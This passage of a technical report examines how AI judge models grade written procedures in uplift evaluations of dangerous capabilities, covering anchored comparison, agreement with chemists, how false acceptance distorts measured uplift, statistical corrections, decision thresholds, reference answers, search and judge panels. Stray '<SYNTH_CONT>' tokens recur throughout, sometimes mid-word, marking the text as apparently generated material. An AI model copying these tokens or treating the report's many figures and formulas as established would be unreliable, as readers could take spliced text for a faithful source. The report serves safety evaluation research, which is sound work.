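Under the keyword rubric, the published procedures scored no higher than the weakest model's answers and about half as high as Claude's. Kaunismaa and colleagues suspect that the model answers used to build the rubrics were inaccurate. The anchors came from the same models, but the published procedures still scored higher than the anchors.

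The researchers caution that the test probably exaggerates how bad keyword rubrics are, because the journal describes research-level chemistry, and models are likely much worse at that than at the tasks in the main evaluation. When models know the usual method, a list of the terms they usually use is a better guide.

The test may also have favoured the published procedures in anchored comparison. Each procedure covers exactly what its question asks, because a model wrote the question from it. The articles are also public, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have learned some of the correct values from them in training.

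Even so, the published procedures scored only 0.6 above parity and 0.7 above DeepSeek-R1's answers. If the anchors were as inaccurate as the rubric results suggest, expert-checked procedures should arguably have outscored them by more. The judge may have missed many of the anchors' errors, as it missed about half of the planted errors.

The length of the anchors could also have affected the results. To improve the anchors, the researchers sometimes had a model merge the best parts of several answers, which usually made the anchors much longer than the answers under test. Longer answers tend to score higher in anchored comparison too, though the effect is small. At the steepest rate found for Llama 3.3 70B, an extra 1,000 characters added 0.14 points. To limit this effect, the researchers aimed for answers of about 6,200 characters in most of their experiments and discarded any that were more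 than 1,000 characters longer or shorter.

### How good an anchor should be

If the anchors were very poor, every answer would score close to 8, and the evaluators could not tell good answers from mediocre ones. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore try to make their anchors better than most of the answers they will grade. Anchors can also be too good. Llama 3.3 70B's average of 0.8 on the published syntheses is near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little room to distinguish it from a weaker model.

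Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor for ranking the others on 750 general questions and writing tasks. They checked each ranking against one based on comparisons between every pair of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.957 for the best anchor, the middling Gemma 3 27B, and 0.818 for the worst, OpenAI's o3. o3 was the strongest of the 22 models and beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 tasks, so those tasks did little to distinguish the other models from one another. The choice of anchor affected agreement with human rankings about as much as the choice of judge did.

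These results suggest choosing anchors of about the same quality as the answers being tested, and replacing them as models improve. The problem may be less severe in chemical evaluations, where the judge gives finer scores, because an anchor that beats one answer by 1 point and another by 3 still separates them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that accounting for the size of each win would make it possible to detect a small difference with 930 tasks instead of 1,143.

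The judge is less consistent when the answers are closer in quality. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement across runs by quality gap, the difference between the two models' average scores on the published syntheses.

| Model compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Quality gap | Points that agreed across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.3 | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 60% |

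Kaunismaa and colleagues give these results as another reason to use strong anchors. A strong anchor helps the judge grade weak answers consistently, because they are far from it in quality. But the judge becomes less consistent on strong answers, which are closer to the anchor and are the ones an evaluator most needs to grade accurately. An evaluator who picks closely matched anchors, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend, will probably need more runs to average out the disagreements between them.

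### Comparing two answers through an anchor

Ranking models through an anchor assumes that if a judge prefers one answer to the anchor and the anchor to a second answer, it will also prefer the first answer to the second. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with three models at a time on general instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality, and on 8% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo had circular preferences on 21% to 23% of instructions in every case.

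The circular preferences mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over many instructions, but the choice of anchor still affected the rankings. They ranked 20 models using each one in turn as the anchor. On average, only 61% of the models kept the same place between two of these rankings. Both judges are old, and a current judge may do better. Using ten anchors should also reduce the influence of any one of them.

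Part of the trouble came from the order of the answers, because judges often favour one position. For GPT-4-Turbo, judging each pair in both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer circles than picking an order at random. Chemical evaluators could also judge each pair in both orders. Kaunismaa and colleagues chose the order at random, which should cancel out a preference for one position over many runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that averaging runs with the same fixed order would not cancel it out.

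### Agreement with chemists

Kaunismaa and colleagues compared the judge with chemistry experts on the same 120 pairs of answers they had used for the keyword rubric, 30 for each of four tasks. The experts, recruited through Surge AI, which supplies human raters, decided which answer in each pair would be more useful to a novice. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama with further training.

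| Method | Chose the same answer as the experts | Correlation with the strength of their preference |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 0.54 |
| Keyword rubric | 75% | 0.32 |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 72% | 0.43 |

The comparison method agreed with the experts on about 16 more of the 120 pairs than the keyword rubric did. The 95% confidence interval for its 88% agreement rate is roughly 82% to 94%. Answer length predicted how strongly the experts preferred one answer better than the keyword rubric did.

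The 88% measures only part of the method, because the judge compared pairs of answers directly, without anchors. In an actual evaluation, the judge would compare each answer with the anchors, and errors in either comparison could change the result. Only 9 of the 120 pairs had two answers by Claude, the strongest of the three models, so the study provides little evidence about close comparisons between good answers. The study also can't show how many of the procedures would work, since the judge and the experts can agree on which of two failing procedures is better.

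The experts gave their verdict before they saw the judge's reasoning, so the reasoning could not influence their choice. They then rated the reasoning on a five-point scale, and gave it one of the top two ratings in 72% of the comparisons. They gave it one of the bottom two in five comparisons, including one where the researchers forgot to include the judge's text. The experts may have given higher ratings to reasoning that supported the choice they had just made.

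These ratings apply to an earlier version of the method, in which the judge discussed ten details per subgoal instead of four. The researchers found the longer texts repetitive, so they reduced the number and reworded the instructions. When they ran the new version on the same 120 pairs, agreement with the experts was 88%, up from 87%. The test wasn't fully independent, because they had already used the experts' comments to improve the instructions, but the small change suggests that the revision did little harm.

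### Faults in the judge's reasoning

According to Surge AI, the judge caught most of the errors the experts found, but it sometimes made numerical mistakes in its own corrections. For example, a judge might notice that a recipe calls for too much salt but miscalculate the right amount. In response, Kaunismaa and colleagues told the judge to take extra care when converting units. The experts did not rate the new version's reasoning, so the study does not show whether these mistakes became rarer.

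The judge can also invent facts, especially when it has to begin each point by stating background knowledge. If it wrongly states that bread dough should prove at 60 °C, it will favour the recipe with the proving temperature closer to that. Kaunismaa and colleagues average over several runs and anchors to limit the effect, but this doesn't remove false claims that recur in every run.

The experts also noticed that the judge could interpret an answer too generously once it had rated that answer as better. Suppose neither of two recipes gives the temperature of the water. A judge that favours the first may interpret it as meaning lukewarm water, but mark the second down for the omission. This exaggerates the difference between the recipes, even when the judge has chosen the right one. When two answers are nearly equal, the judge's early preference may vary from run to run, and this bias would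 then exaggerate the small difference in either direction.

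## How judge errors distort measured uplift

Measured uplift is the pass rate of people who had the AI model minus the pass rate of people who did not. If a judge grades the procedures they write, its errors affect both rates, and the subtraction does not remove them.

### The observed pass rate

Let p be the share of procedures that would work, a the judge's true acceptance rate and b its false acceptance rate. The judge passes a share a of the working procedures and a share b of the failing ones, so the observed pass rate is

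q = a·p + b·(1 − p)

If a and b are the same for both groups, subtracting the pass rate without the model (q₀) from the pass rate with it (q₁) gives

q₁ − q₀ = (a − b)·(p₁ − p₀)

The measured uplift is therefore the true uplift multiplied by a − b, which is less than 1 for any imperfect judge. In the table, the model raises the true success rate from 10% to 40%, and both judges pass 95% of working procedures.

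| | Without the model | With the model | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4.0 |
| Weak judge (b = 0.50) | 54.5% | 68% | 13.5 points | 1.2 |
| Stronger judge (b = 0.10) | 18.5% | 44% | 25.5 points | 2.4 |

The weak judge overstates how often people succeed and understates how much the model helps them. Of every 100 procedures in each group, 90 fail in the group without the model and 60 fail in the group with it. The weak judge passes half of these failed procedures, which adds 45 false passes to the group without the model and 30 to the group with it.

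The observed pass rate can also be too low. Lee and colleagues show that false passes and false rejections cancel out when the true pass rate p equals b / (b + 1 − a), which is 91% for the weak judge and 67% for the stronger one. The observed rate is too high when p is below that point and too low when p is above it.

The factor a − b is called Youden's J in medical testing. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that evaluators comparing models should choose a judge by J rather than by accuracy. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of these and wrongly flagged 15% of the others, while judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B was more accurate (90% compared with 85%) because most responses broke no rule. But J is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so A would preserve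 more of a real difference between two models.

A smaller measured difference also takes more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the uplift in the table at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 29 procedures per group with perfect grading, 48 with the stronger judge and 200 with the weak one. The median study size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews was 110 people. If each person wrote one procedure and the weak judge graded them, a study of that size would miss this 30-point uplift about two times in three.

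### When the judge treats the groups differently

The judge's error rates may differ between the two groups. People with the model are likely to submit polished procedures that give a reason for each step, and plausible reasons make many judges more lenient. Suppose the model does not help, and 10% of the procedures in each group work. The judge passes 95% of the working procedures, but it also passes 30% of the failing ones when they are plain and 60% when they are polished. The observed pass rates are then 36.5% without the model and 63.5% with it, a false uplift of 27 percentage points.

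If only the false acceptance rate differs, b₀ without the model and b₁ with it, the measured uplift is

q₁ − q₀ = (a − b₀)·(p₁ − p₀) + (b₁ − b₀)·(1 − p₁)

The first term is the true uplift, shrunk as before. The second arises only because the judge treats the two groups differently, and it is largest when most procedures fail, as they often do on difficult tasks.

The two terms can work against each other. With the same judge and a true uplift from 10% to 40%, the measured uplift is 37.5 points instead of 30, because the leniency toward polished answers outweighs the shrinkage. If the false acceptance rates were swapped, the model would appear to make people 7.5 points worse. That could happen if people without the model wrote vague procedures and the judge filled in the gaps, as Zhu's judge sometimes did with missing facts.

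*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in a comparison of two small models on questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but when Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. The judge's a − b was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

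A judge that usually agrees with experts can still distort measured uplift. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that a judge with 90% agreement can make a pass rate 10 percentage points too high if all its errors are false passes, or 10 points too low if they are all false rejections. If its errors are all false passes in one group and all false rejections in the other, the measured uplift is off by 20 points.

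### Why better answers are harder to grade

A judge's false acceptance rate depends partly on how many errors the failing procedures contain. Under the same assumptions as in the planted-error estimate, that the judge finds errors independently and rejects a procedure for a single one, a judge with mistake recall r passes a procedure with k critical errors with probability

b = (1 − r)ᵏ

The best judge in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* has r = 0.51, which gives the earlier table's values of 49% for one error and 12% for three.

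Suppose that 10% of the procedures from both last year's model and this year's model work. Each failing procedure contains three critical errors if the older model wrote it and one if the newer model did. A judge that passes 95% of working procedures and has 51% recall on critical errors would pass 20% of the older model's procedures and 54% of the newer model's, although both models write the same share of working procedures. The newer model's procedures may be more useful to a skilled person who could fix the remaining error, but the pass rate is supposed to measure whether they work as written. The judge's recall would have to rise to 88% to keep its false acceptance rate at the older model's 12%.

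In the next table, the same judge grades the 20-step procedures from the beginning of the report, in which the model gets each step right with a fixed probability. To keep the calculation simple, we assume the judge never marks a correct step as wrong.

| Probability that each step is right | Procedures that work | Procedures that the judge passes | Failing procedures that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
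| 90% | 12% | 35% | 26% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 37% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 47% |

The judge stays the same, but its false acceptance rate almost doubles as the model improves, because more of the failing procedures have only one error. The measured improvement from the first row to the second happens to be nearly right, at 25 points instead of 24. From the second row to the third, it is only about 30 points instead of 46.

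Several of the assumptions behind these figures are doubtful:

- **Independence.** A judge's misses may cluster. In the extreme case, a judge with a recall of 51% finds every error in 51% of the procedures and none in the rest. It then passes 49% of the failing procedures, however many errors they contain. Zhu found evidence of such clustering. When Zhu scattered errors at random at the judge's measured rates, the simulated verdicts on different facts were less consistent with each other than the real ones in all but 1.7% of the simulations.
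- **Rejection after one error.** A judge that works out a weighted average may notice a fatal error and take off only a few points. The false acceptance rate is then higher than the formula gives.
- **A fixed recall.** Judges find obvious errors more often than subtle ones. If a better model makes subtler errors as well as fewer of them, r falls while k falls, and the judge passes even more of the failing procedures.
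- **No false alarms.** A judge that wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps also rejects some faulty procedures for the wrong reason. With one critical error in 20 steps, its false acceptance rate falls from 49% to 33%, but its true acceptance rate falls from 100% to 67%. The difference between the two rates shrinks from 0.51 to 0.33, so it distorts uplift more than before.

### Correcting the pass rate

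An evaluator who knows a and b can solve the pass-rate formula for the true share of working procedures:

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

For the weak judge's 68%, the formula gives (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.40, the correct value. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for judge models.

The evaluator has to estimate a and b by having experts grade a sample of the same procedures, and dividing by a − b magnifies any mistake in the estimates. If the evaluator estimates the weak judge's false acceptance rate at 45% when it is actually 50%, the corrected success rate without the model comes out at 19%, almost twice the true 10%. The same 5-point mistake with the stronger judge gives 15%.

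Lee and colleagues' variance formula shows how the uncertainty adds up:

Var(p) ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·b(1 − b)/m₀ + p²·a(1 − a)/m₁ ] / (a − b)²

Here n is the number of procedures that only the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failing and working procedures in the experts' sample. Grading more procedures with the judge shrinks only the first term, and the other two shrink only if experts grade more procedures.

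A second method, called PPI++, starts from the experts' results and uses the judge to adjust them:

p = (experts' pass rate on the sample) + λ·(judge's pass rate on all procedures − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose experts find that 8% of a sample of procedures work, and the weak judge passes 52% of the sample but 54.5% of all the procedures. The sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate should be raised by the 2.5-point difference multiplied by a weight, λ. This weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. For this judge, λ is about 0.16, which raises the estimate to 8.4%. For a useless judge, λ would be zero and the estimate would stay at 8%.

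The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the two methods' estimates of the true 30-point uplift. Experts grade a random sample of 200 procedures from each group, and the judge grades so many that its pass rates are practically exact.

| Method | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with a and b | ± 19.4 | ± 6.5 |
| Experts' grades alone, without the judge | ± 8.0 | ± 8.0 |
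| PPI++ | ± 7.2 | ± 4.8 |

With the weak judge, the first method more than doubles the uncertainty compared with ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula beats the experts' grades alone. A judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers has to be correct on at least 85% of them, and 85% is enough only when half of the answers are right. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another set of general instructions.

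### Why each group needs its own expert grades

Measuring a and b once and using them for both groups saves money on experts, but it can make the uplift estimate less accurate than applying no correction. In the example of plain and polished answers, suppose the evaluator measures the judge's false acceptance rate only on plain answers. The corrected success rate is still 10% without the model, but with the model it becomes (0.635 − 0.30) / 0.65, or about 52%. The true uplift is zero, but the raw pass rates give an uplift of 27 percentage points, and the corrected rates give almost 42.

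Fiedler observed the same effect in the biology comparison, where Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points ahead:

| Method (Mistral Large as judge) | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same a and b for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate a and b | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

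The shared correction moved the estimate further in the wrong direction, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. Using separate samples avoided this confident error, but a − b was so close to zero for Gemma's answers that the interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead. Fiedler concludes that no method fully corrects for a judge this poor.

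Fiedler recommends reporting a − b for each group and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. Sharing a correction between groups requires the interval for that difference to include zero, but this does not make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied at 0.3 points apart and the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

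Sharing has one legitimate use. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays valid when the proportion of working procedures changes, as long as a and b do not. An evaluator who has shown that a judge treats two groups alike could therefore keep using the old expert grades. PPI++ doesn't allow this, because its sample must come from the group it describes. In an uplift study, the assumption that the judge treats both groups alike is hard to defend, because one group had help with its writing by design.

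Evaluators might instead try to remove the effect of polish statistically, such as by subtracting the credit the judge seems to give for length. This can make the results worse when the better answers really are longer. In a test with seven answers per question, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that removing the length preference lowered the method's recovery of the two best answers from 58% to 52%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes sorting the answers into types on which the judge performs differently and estimating its error rates for each type. That still requires grades of known accuracy for every type.

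Statistics that need no expert grades can't reveal the judge's errors. Zhu computed a standard measure of internal consistency from educational testing, which was 0.522 for the lenient judge's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts without errors.

### How many expert grades a judge can save

The number of expert grades a judge saves depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the truth. According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, no unbiased method can make an expert grade worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) grades used without a judge, however many procedures the judge reads. In the running example, 200 expert grades for the group with the model are worth about 260 with the weak judge and about 675 with the stronger one.

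If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The judge can therefore at most double the value of the expert grades, which is the paper's theorem about judges that are no better than the model they grade.

Suppose 90 of a model's 100 procedures work, and the judge wrongly rejects 9 of these and wrongly passes 2 of the 10 that fail. The judge is right 89% of the time, but it makes 11 errors, one more than the model it is grading. More than half of the 17 procedures it rejects would work. Combining its verdicts with 200 expert grades gives an estimate about as precise as 290 expert grades alone would give.

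The theorem also applies to tasks so hard that most procedures fail, as dangerous tasks often are. The algebra stays the same if success and failure are swapped, so the limit also holds when the failure rate is at least as high as the judge's accuracy. In the group without the model, 90% of the procedures fail and the weak judge grades 54.5% of them correctly. With this judge's help, 200 expert grades are worth only as much as about 216 expert grades alone.

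The theorem assumes that the experts' sample is random, so evaluators may do slightly better than its limit by sampling more from the types of answers where the judge is unreliable. It also assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. A specialised checker, or a task where checking is much easier, can save more expert labels. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for PPI-type methods rises from two to four.

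In the paper's experiments with 2024 models, the savings were usually below the theorem's upper limit. On a large multiple-choice test, strong judges produced savings of more than a factor of two only when they graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. A developer testing its newest model rarely has a judge that much stronger.

### Decisions at a safety threshold

A developer might set a threshold for the success rate (the share of procedures written with the model that work), for uplift, or for both. The table shows what happens when the thresholds are 30% for the success rate and 20 percentage points for uplift. The strict judge, a new example, passes only 60% of working procedures and 5% of failing ones.

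| Case | Success rate with the model | Decision | Uplift | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 40%, measured as 68% | Correct | 30 points, measured as 13.5 | Danger missed |
| Stronger judge | 40%, measured as 44% | Correct | 30 points, measured as 25.5 | Correct |
| Strict judge | 40%, measured as 27% | Danger missed | 30 points, measured as 16.5 | Danger missed |
| Judge lenient toward polish | 10%, measured as 63.5% | False alarm | 0 points, measured as 27 | False alarm |

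The weak judge would pass half of the procedures even if none of them worked, so it would put every model above the 30% threshold. Its one correct decision is therefore little evidence that it judges accurately. Its errors overstate risk when the threshold is a success rate and understate risk when the threshold is an uplift.

Judge errors matter most when the threshold is a ratio. The weak judge's pass rate always falls between 50% and 95%, so the ratio between two groups' pass rates can't exceed 1.9. If the developer's threshold were a doubling of the success rate, no model could reach it, however much it helped.

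One remedy is to move the threshold instead of correcting the pass rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a threshold t for the true rate into a threshold for the judge's pass rate:

t′ = b + (a − b)·t

A threshold of 20% working procedures becomes a judge pass rate, t′, of 59% for the weak judge and 27% for the stronger one. Feng and colleagues then lower t′ by a safety margin for uncertainty in the pass rate and in the estimates of a and b. The evaluator clears the model only if the judge's pass rate is below the lowered t′, which keeps the chance of clearing a model at or above the original threshold to about 5%.

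This protection also makes the evaluator less likely to clear models that are actually below the threshold. Suppose a model's true rate is 10%, half the threshold, and the judge grades 1,000 procedures while experts grade 200. The safety margin lowers the marks to about 53% for the weak judge and 23% for the stronger one. The evaluator would then clear the model about 36% of the time with the weak judge and about 97% of the time with the stronger one, compared with about 99% using the 200 expert grades alone.

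## Reference answers, split tasks, panels and critics

Statistical corrections leave the judge's individual verdicts unchanged. To improve those verdicts, evaluators can give the judge facts it lacks, split its task into smaller checks, or add other models as jurors or critics. They can also avoid using a judge by choosing harmless tasks whose results they can measure.

### Reference answers

A correct answer written by an expert gives the judge facts it may not have learned, which is why human-written answers helped so much in *No Free Labels*. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) measured this benefit by having five models mark students' answers to school and textbook physics questions, with and without the official solution. The table shows the models' average marking error as a share of the available marks.

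| Judge | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude | 12.0% | 6.5% |
| Grok | 11.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemini | 9.2% | 7.0% |

DeepSeek was the least accurate judge without the solutions, but with them it did about as well as Claude and Grok did without.

All five models did worse when given a deliberately wrong solution than when given none. They often gave almost no marks to correct answers because the answers differed from the wrong solution.

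A judge that defers to the reference this much may also reject a valid method that the reference doesn't use. Suppose the reference for removing limescale from a kettle uses citric acid. A judge that only looks for a match with the reference would reject vinegar, which also works, along with table salt, which doesn't.

Judges can also rely on the reference too little. This happened in Lee and colleagues' experiment with wrong references, and using a larger judge didn't solve the problem. A reference may therefore fail to correct a judge that has learned something false. Evaluators have to test whether the judge they plan to use follows the reference or overrides it, because they can't assume either.

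The instructions for using a reference also matter. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that judges improve only modestly when given a reference without an explanation of how to use it, and that more specific instructions produce better results. One version told the judge to choose the answer most similar to the reference in meaning and style, which would work poorly for procedures with several valid methods. It would probably be safer to tell the judge to take facts from the reference but accept other methods that work.

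Evaluators could also supply one reference for each common method, but this takes a lot of expert time, and a model may still use a method that has no reference.

### Letting the judge search

Searching the web costs less than hiring an expert and can turn up methods that the expert didn't think of. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, designed a system that searches only when the judge is unsure:

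1. The judge decides whether an answer is right without any help. The system calculates its uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to the possible verdicts.
2. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the system searches the web for the question, and the judge grades the answer again with the top three results.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict and the system flags the answer for a person to review.

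The researchers set both thresholds using answers they already knew to be right or wrong. They aimed to keep the share of wrong verdicts below a chosen limit with 95% confidence.

Tests of the system used four sets of 2,000 factual questions and judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters. On one set, with at most 20% of its verdicts allowed to be wrong, Qwen3-8B could grade only 7% of the answers from memory but 82% with search. When the limit was 10%, it could grade only 2% even with search. It also graded fewer answers by a stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B, reaching 47% at the 20% limit.

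Search results made the judge more uncertain in 14% to 29% of cases. The second threshold is meant to catch these cases, so that the judge abstains instead of guessing.

A limit on wrong verdicts also doesn't guarantee a useful judge. Suppose 10 of 100 procedures work. A judge that rejects all 100 is wrong about only 10, so it meets a 20% limit even though its verdicts don't help the evaluator identify which procedures work. A judge that passes the 10 working procedures and 20 others also meets the limit, although two-thirds of the procedures it passes would fail. For uplift evaluations, the thresholds would have to limit false acceptances and false rejections separately.

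The guarantee applies only to answers similar to those used to set the thresholds. If a new model's procedures differ from those answers, experts would have to grade a new sample. Badshah and colleagues also tested only short answers, for which one search on the question may be enough. A 20-step procedure could require a separate search for each temperature and solvent, and these searches may miss errors because many web pages contain the same mistakes that models learn from them.

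### Splitting an answer into small checks

To stop an average from hiding a fatal error, evaluators can have the judge grade each step separately and fail any procedure with a very low score on a critical step. But this works only if the judge gives the bad step a low score.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges notice more errors when they grade an answer in pieces. The answers came from research agents, AI systems that search for information and write reports. A language model put one error into either a final report or the record of the agent's work, and two people checked every altered version. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a higher score than the altered version.

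When the 14 judges scored each text as a whole, the best succeeded on only 46% of the reasoning errors, 55% of the errors in using tools, and 48% of the errors in reports. The researchers then had four judges grade sections of reports and single steps of the agents' reasoning. They also tried a rubric with separate scores for several qualities.

| Judge | Report, whole | Report, in pieces | Report, in pieces with rubric | Reasoning, whole | Reasoning, in pieces | Reasoning, in pieces with rubric |
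|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% | 3.6% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% | 22.9% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% | 25.0% | 55.7% | 55.4% |

Grading in pieces helped every judge on both reports and reasoning. The rubric's effect depended much more on the judge's capability. On reports, it added 20 to 34 points for the two stronger judges but only 8 or 9 for the Qwen models. On reasoning, it made almost no difference to the stronger judges and lowered the Qwen models' results by 6 and 13 points. The researchers suggest that a weak judge struggles to follow a long record while keeping several scores apart.

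This seems to conflict with Dev and colleagues' finding that weak judges did nearly as well as strong ones when they graded one rubric item at a time. But those biology rubrics listed the facts the judge should look for. The rubric in *Time to REFLECT* covered general qualities, such as relevance and faithfulness to the evidence, so the judge still had to find the error itself.

The gains from splitting may also be smaller than they look. Giving both versions the same score counted as a failure, but a judge that scored at random and never tied would succeed half the time. If grading in pieces produced fewer ties, part of the improvement would have come from that rather than from finding more errors.

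Some errors are easier to find in the whole text. The judges were better at noticing that an answer had drifted off topic when they read all of it. Contradictions between distant steps of a laboratory procedure are also easy to miss when the judge sees one step at a time. Evaluators can reduce this risk by showing the judge the full procedure while it grades each step, and by adding a final check for contradictions.

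Adding checks raises the cost and creates more opportunities for false alarms. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, described below, grading one criterion at a time cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as grading the whole rubric at once. The increase is small compared with the cost of an expert's time. False alarms are a bigger concern because they add up over many steps.

### Panels and repeated grading

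A panel of judges that decides by majority vote corrects a member's error only if most members don't make the same error. Suppose a panel has three judges, and each passes 90% of working procedures and 30% of failing ones.

| | Working procedures passed | Failing procedures passed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 30% |
| Three judges with independent errors | 97% | 22% |
| Three judges with identical errors | 90% | 30% |

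The panel is better than any of its members in both respects if the judges' errors are independent, but if the errors are identical, it is no better than a single judge and costs more to run.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 20 of 100 failing procedures contain an error that no judge has learned to recognise, and that each judge independently passes 10 of the other 80. Each judge still passes 30% of the failing procedures. A panel of nine would pass about 20%, nearly all of them procedures with the unrecognised error, and adding more judges couldn't bring that rate below 20%. If the judges' errors were fully independent, a panel of nine would pass only 10%.

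Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel contains with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)·φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6.

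The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, about the same as its best member (71.8%). Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so evaluators should be careful about treating a unanimous panel as proof that a procedure works.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompt styles and training runs did not remove their shared errors. It also shows that counting every vote as a separate observation can mislead an evaluator. In one example, ten judges compared 100 pairs of answers, and the result was statistically significant when the evaluator counted 1,000 votes but not when they counted 100 pairs.

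Repeated votes by a single model are even less independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small Qwen3 judges' errors correlated at 0.94 or higher across votes. One vote by the smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five was right 48.2% of the time. Repeated grading is still useful for measuring and reducing random variation, but these judges showed little of it.

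*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a judge with a very different design would make different mistakes. It compared Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, with three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges graded 5,003 answer-criterion pairs, all with human labels, from sources including chemistry answers, health advice and student essays.

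The researchers picked Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections that used graded scales. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated it 94.8% of the time. The pattern was similar but weaker for Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, at 86.5% compared with an expected 47.9%.

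Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the verdicts in juries and took the median. No jury was significantly more accurate than its best member. In another arrangement, Jev judged the cases it was confident about and a language model judged the rest. This often cut costs by more than half, but with the cheaper language models it improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. The arrangement can beat the language model alone only on cases that Jev gets right and the language model gets wrong, and there were few of these.

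Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Among answers graded by several people, most of Jev's confident errors were on cases where the graders disagreed with each other. The 96.0% figure also didn't include the chemistry answers, so it may not apply exactly to technical procedures. But there is no obvious reason why models would share fewer errors there, since they learned their chemistry from much the same texts.

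Letting judges discuss a case can make their judgments worse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), groups of three to seven judges deliberated about scientific and technological claims. In groups of similar models, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse groups showed the opposite pattern, but no group method significantly improved the models' accuracy.

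Panels work better when the judgement requires little specialised knowledge. *BioTIER* (2026) used three models to decide whether answers to 542 biology prompts were refusals, and all three agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded. A model needs no biology to recognise most refusals. *BioTIER* doesn't assess whether the biology in the answers is right, which is a harder task.

### A critic for a weak judge

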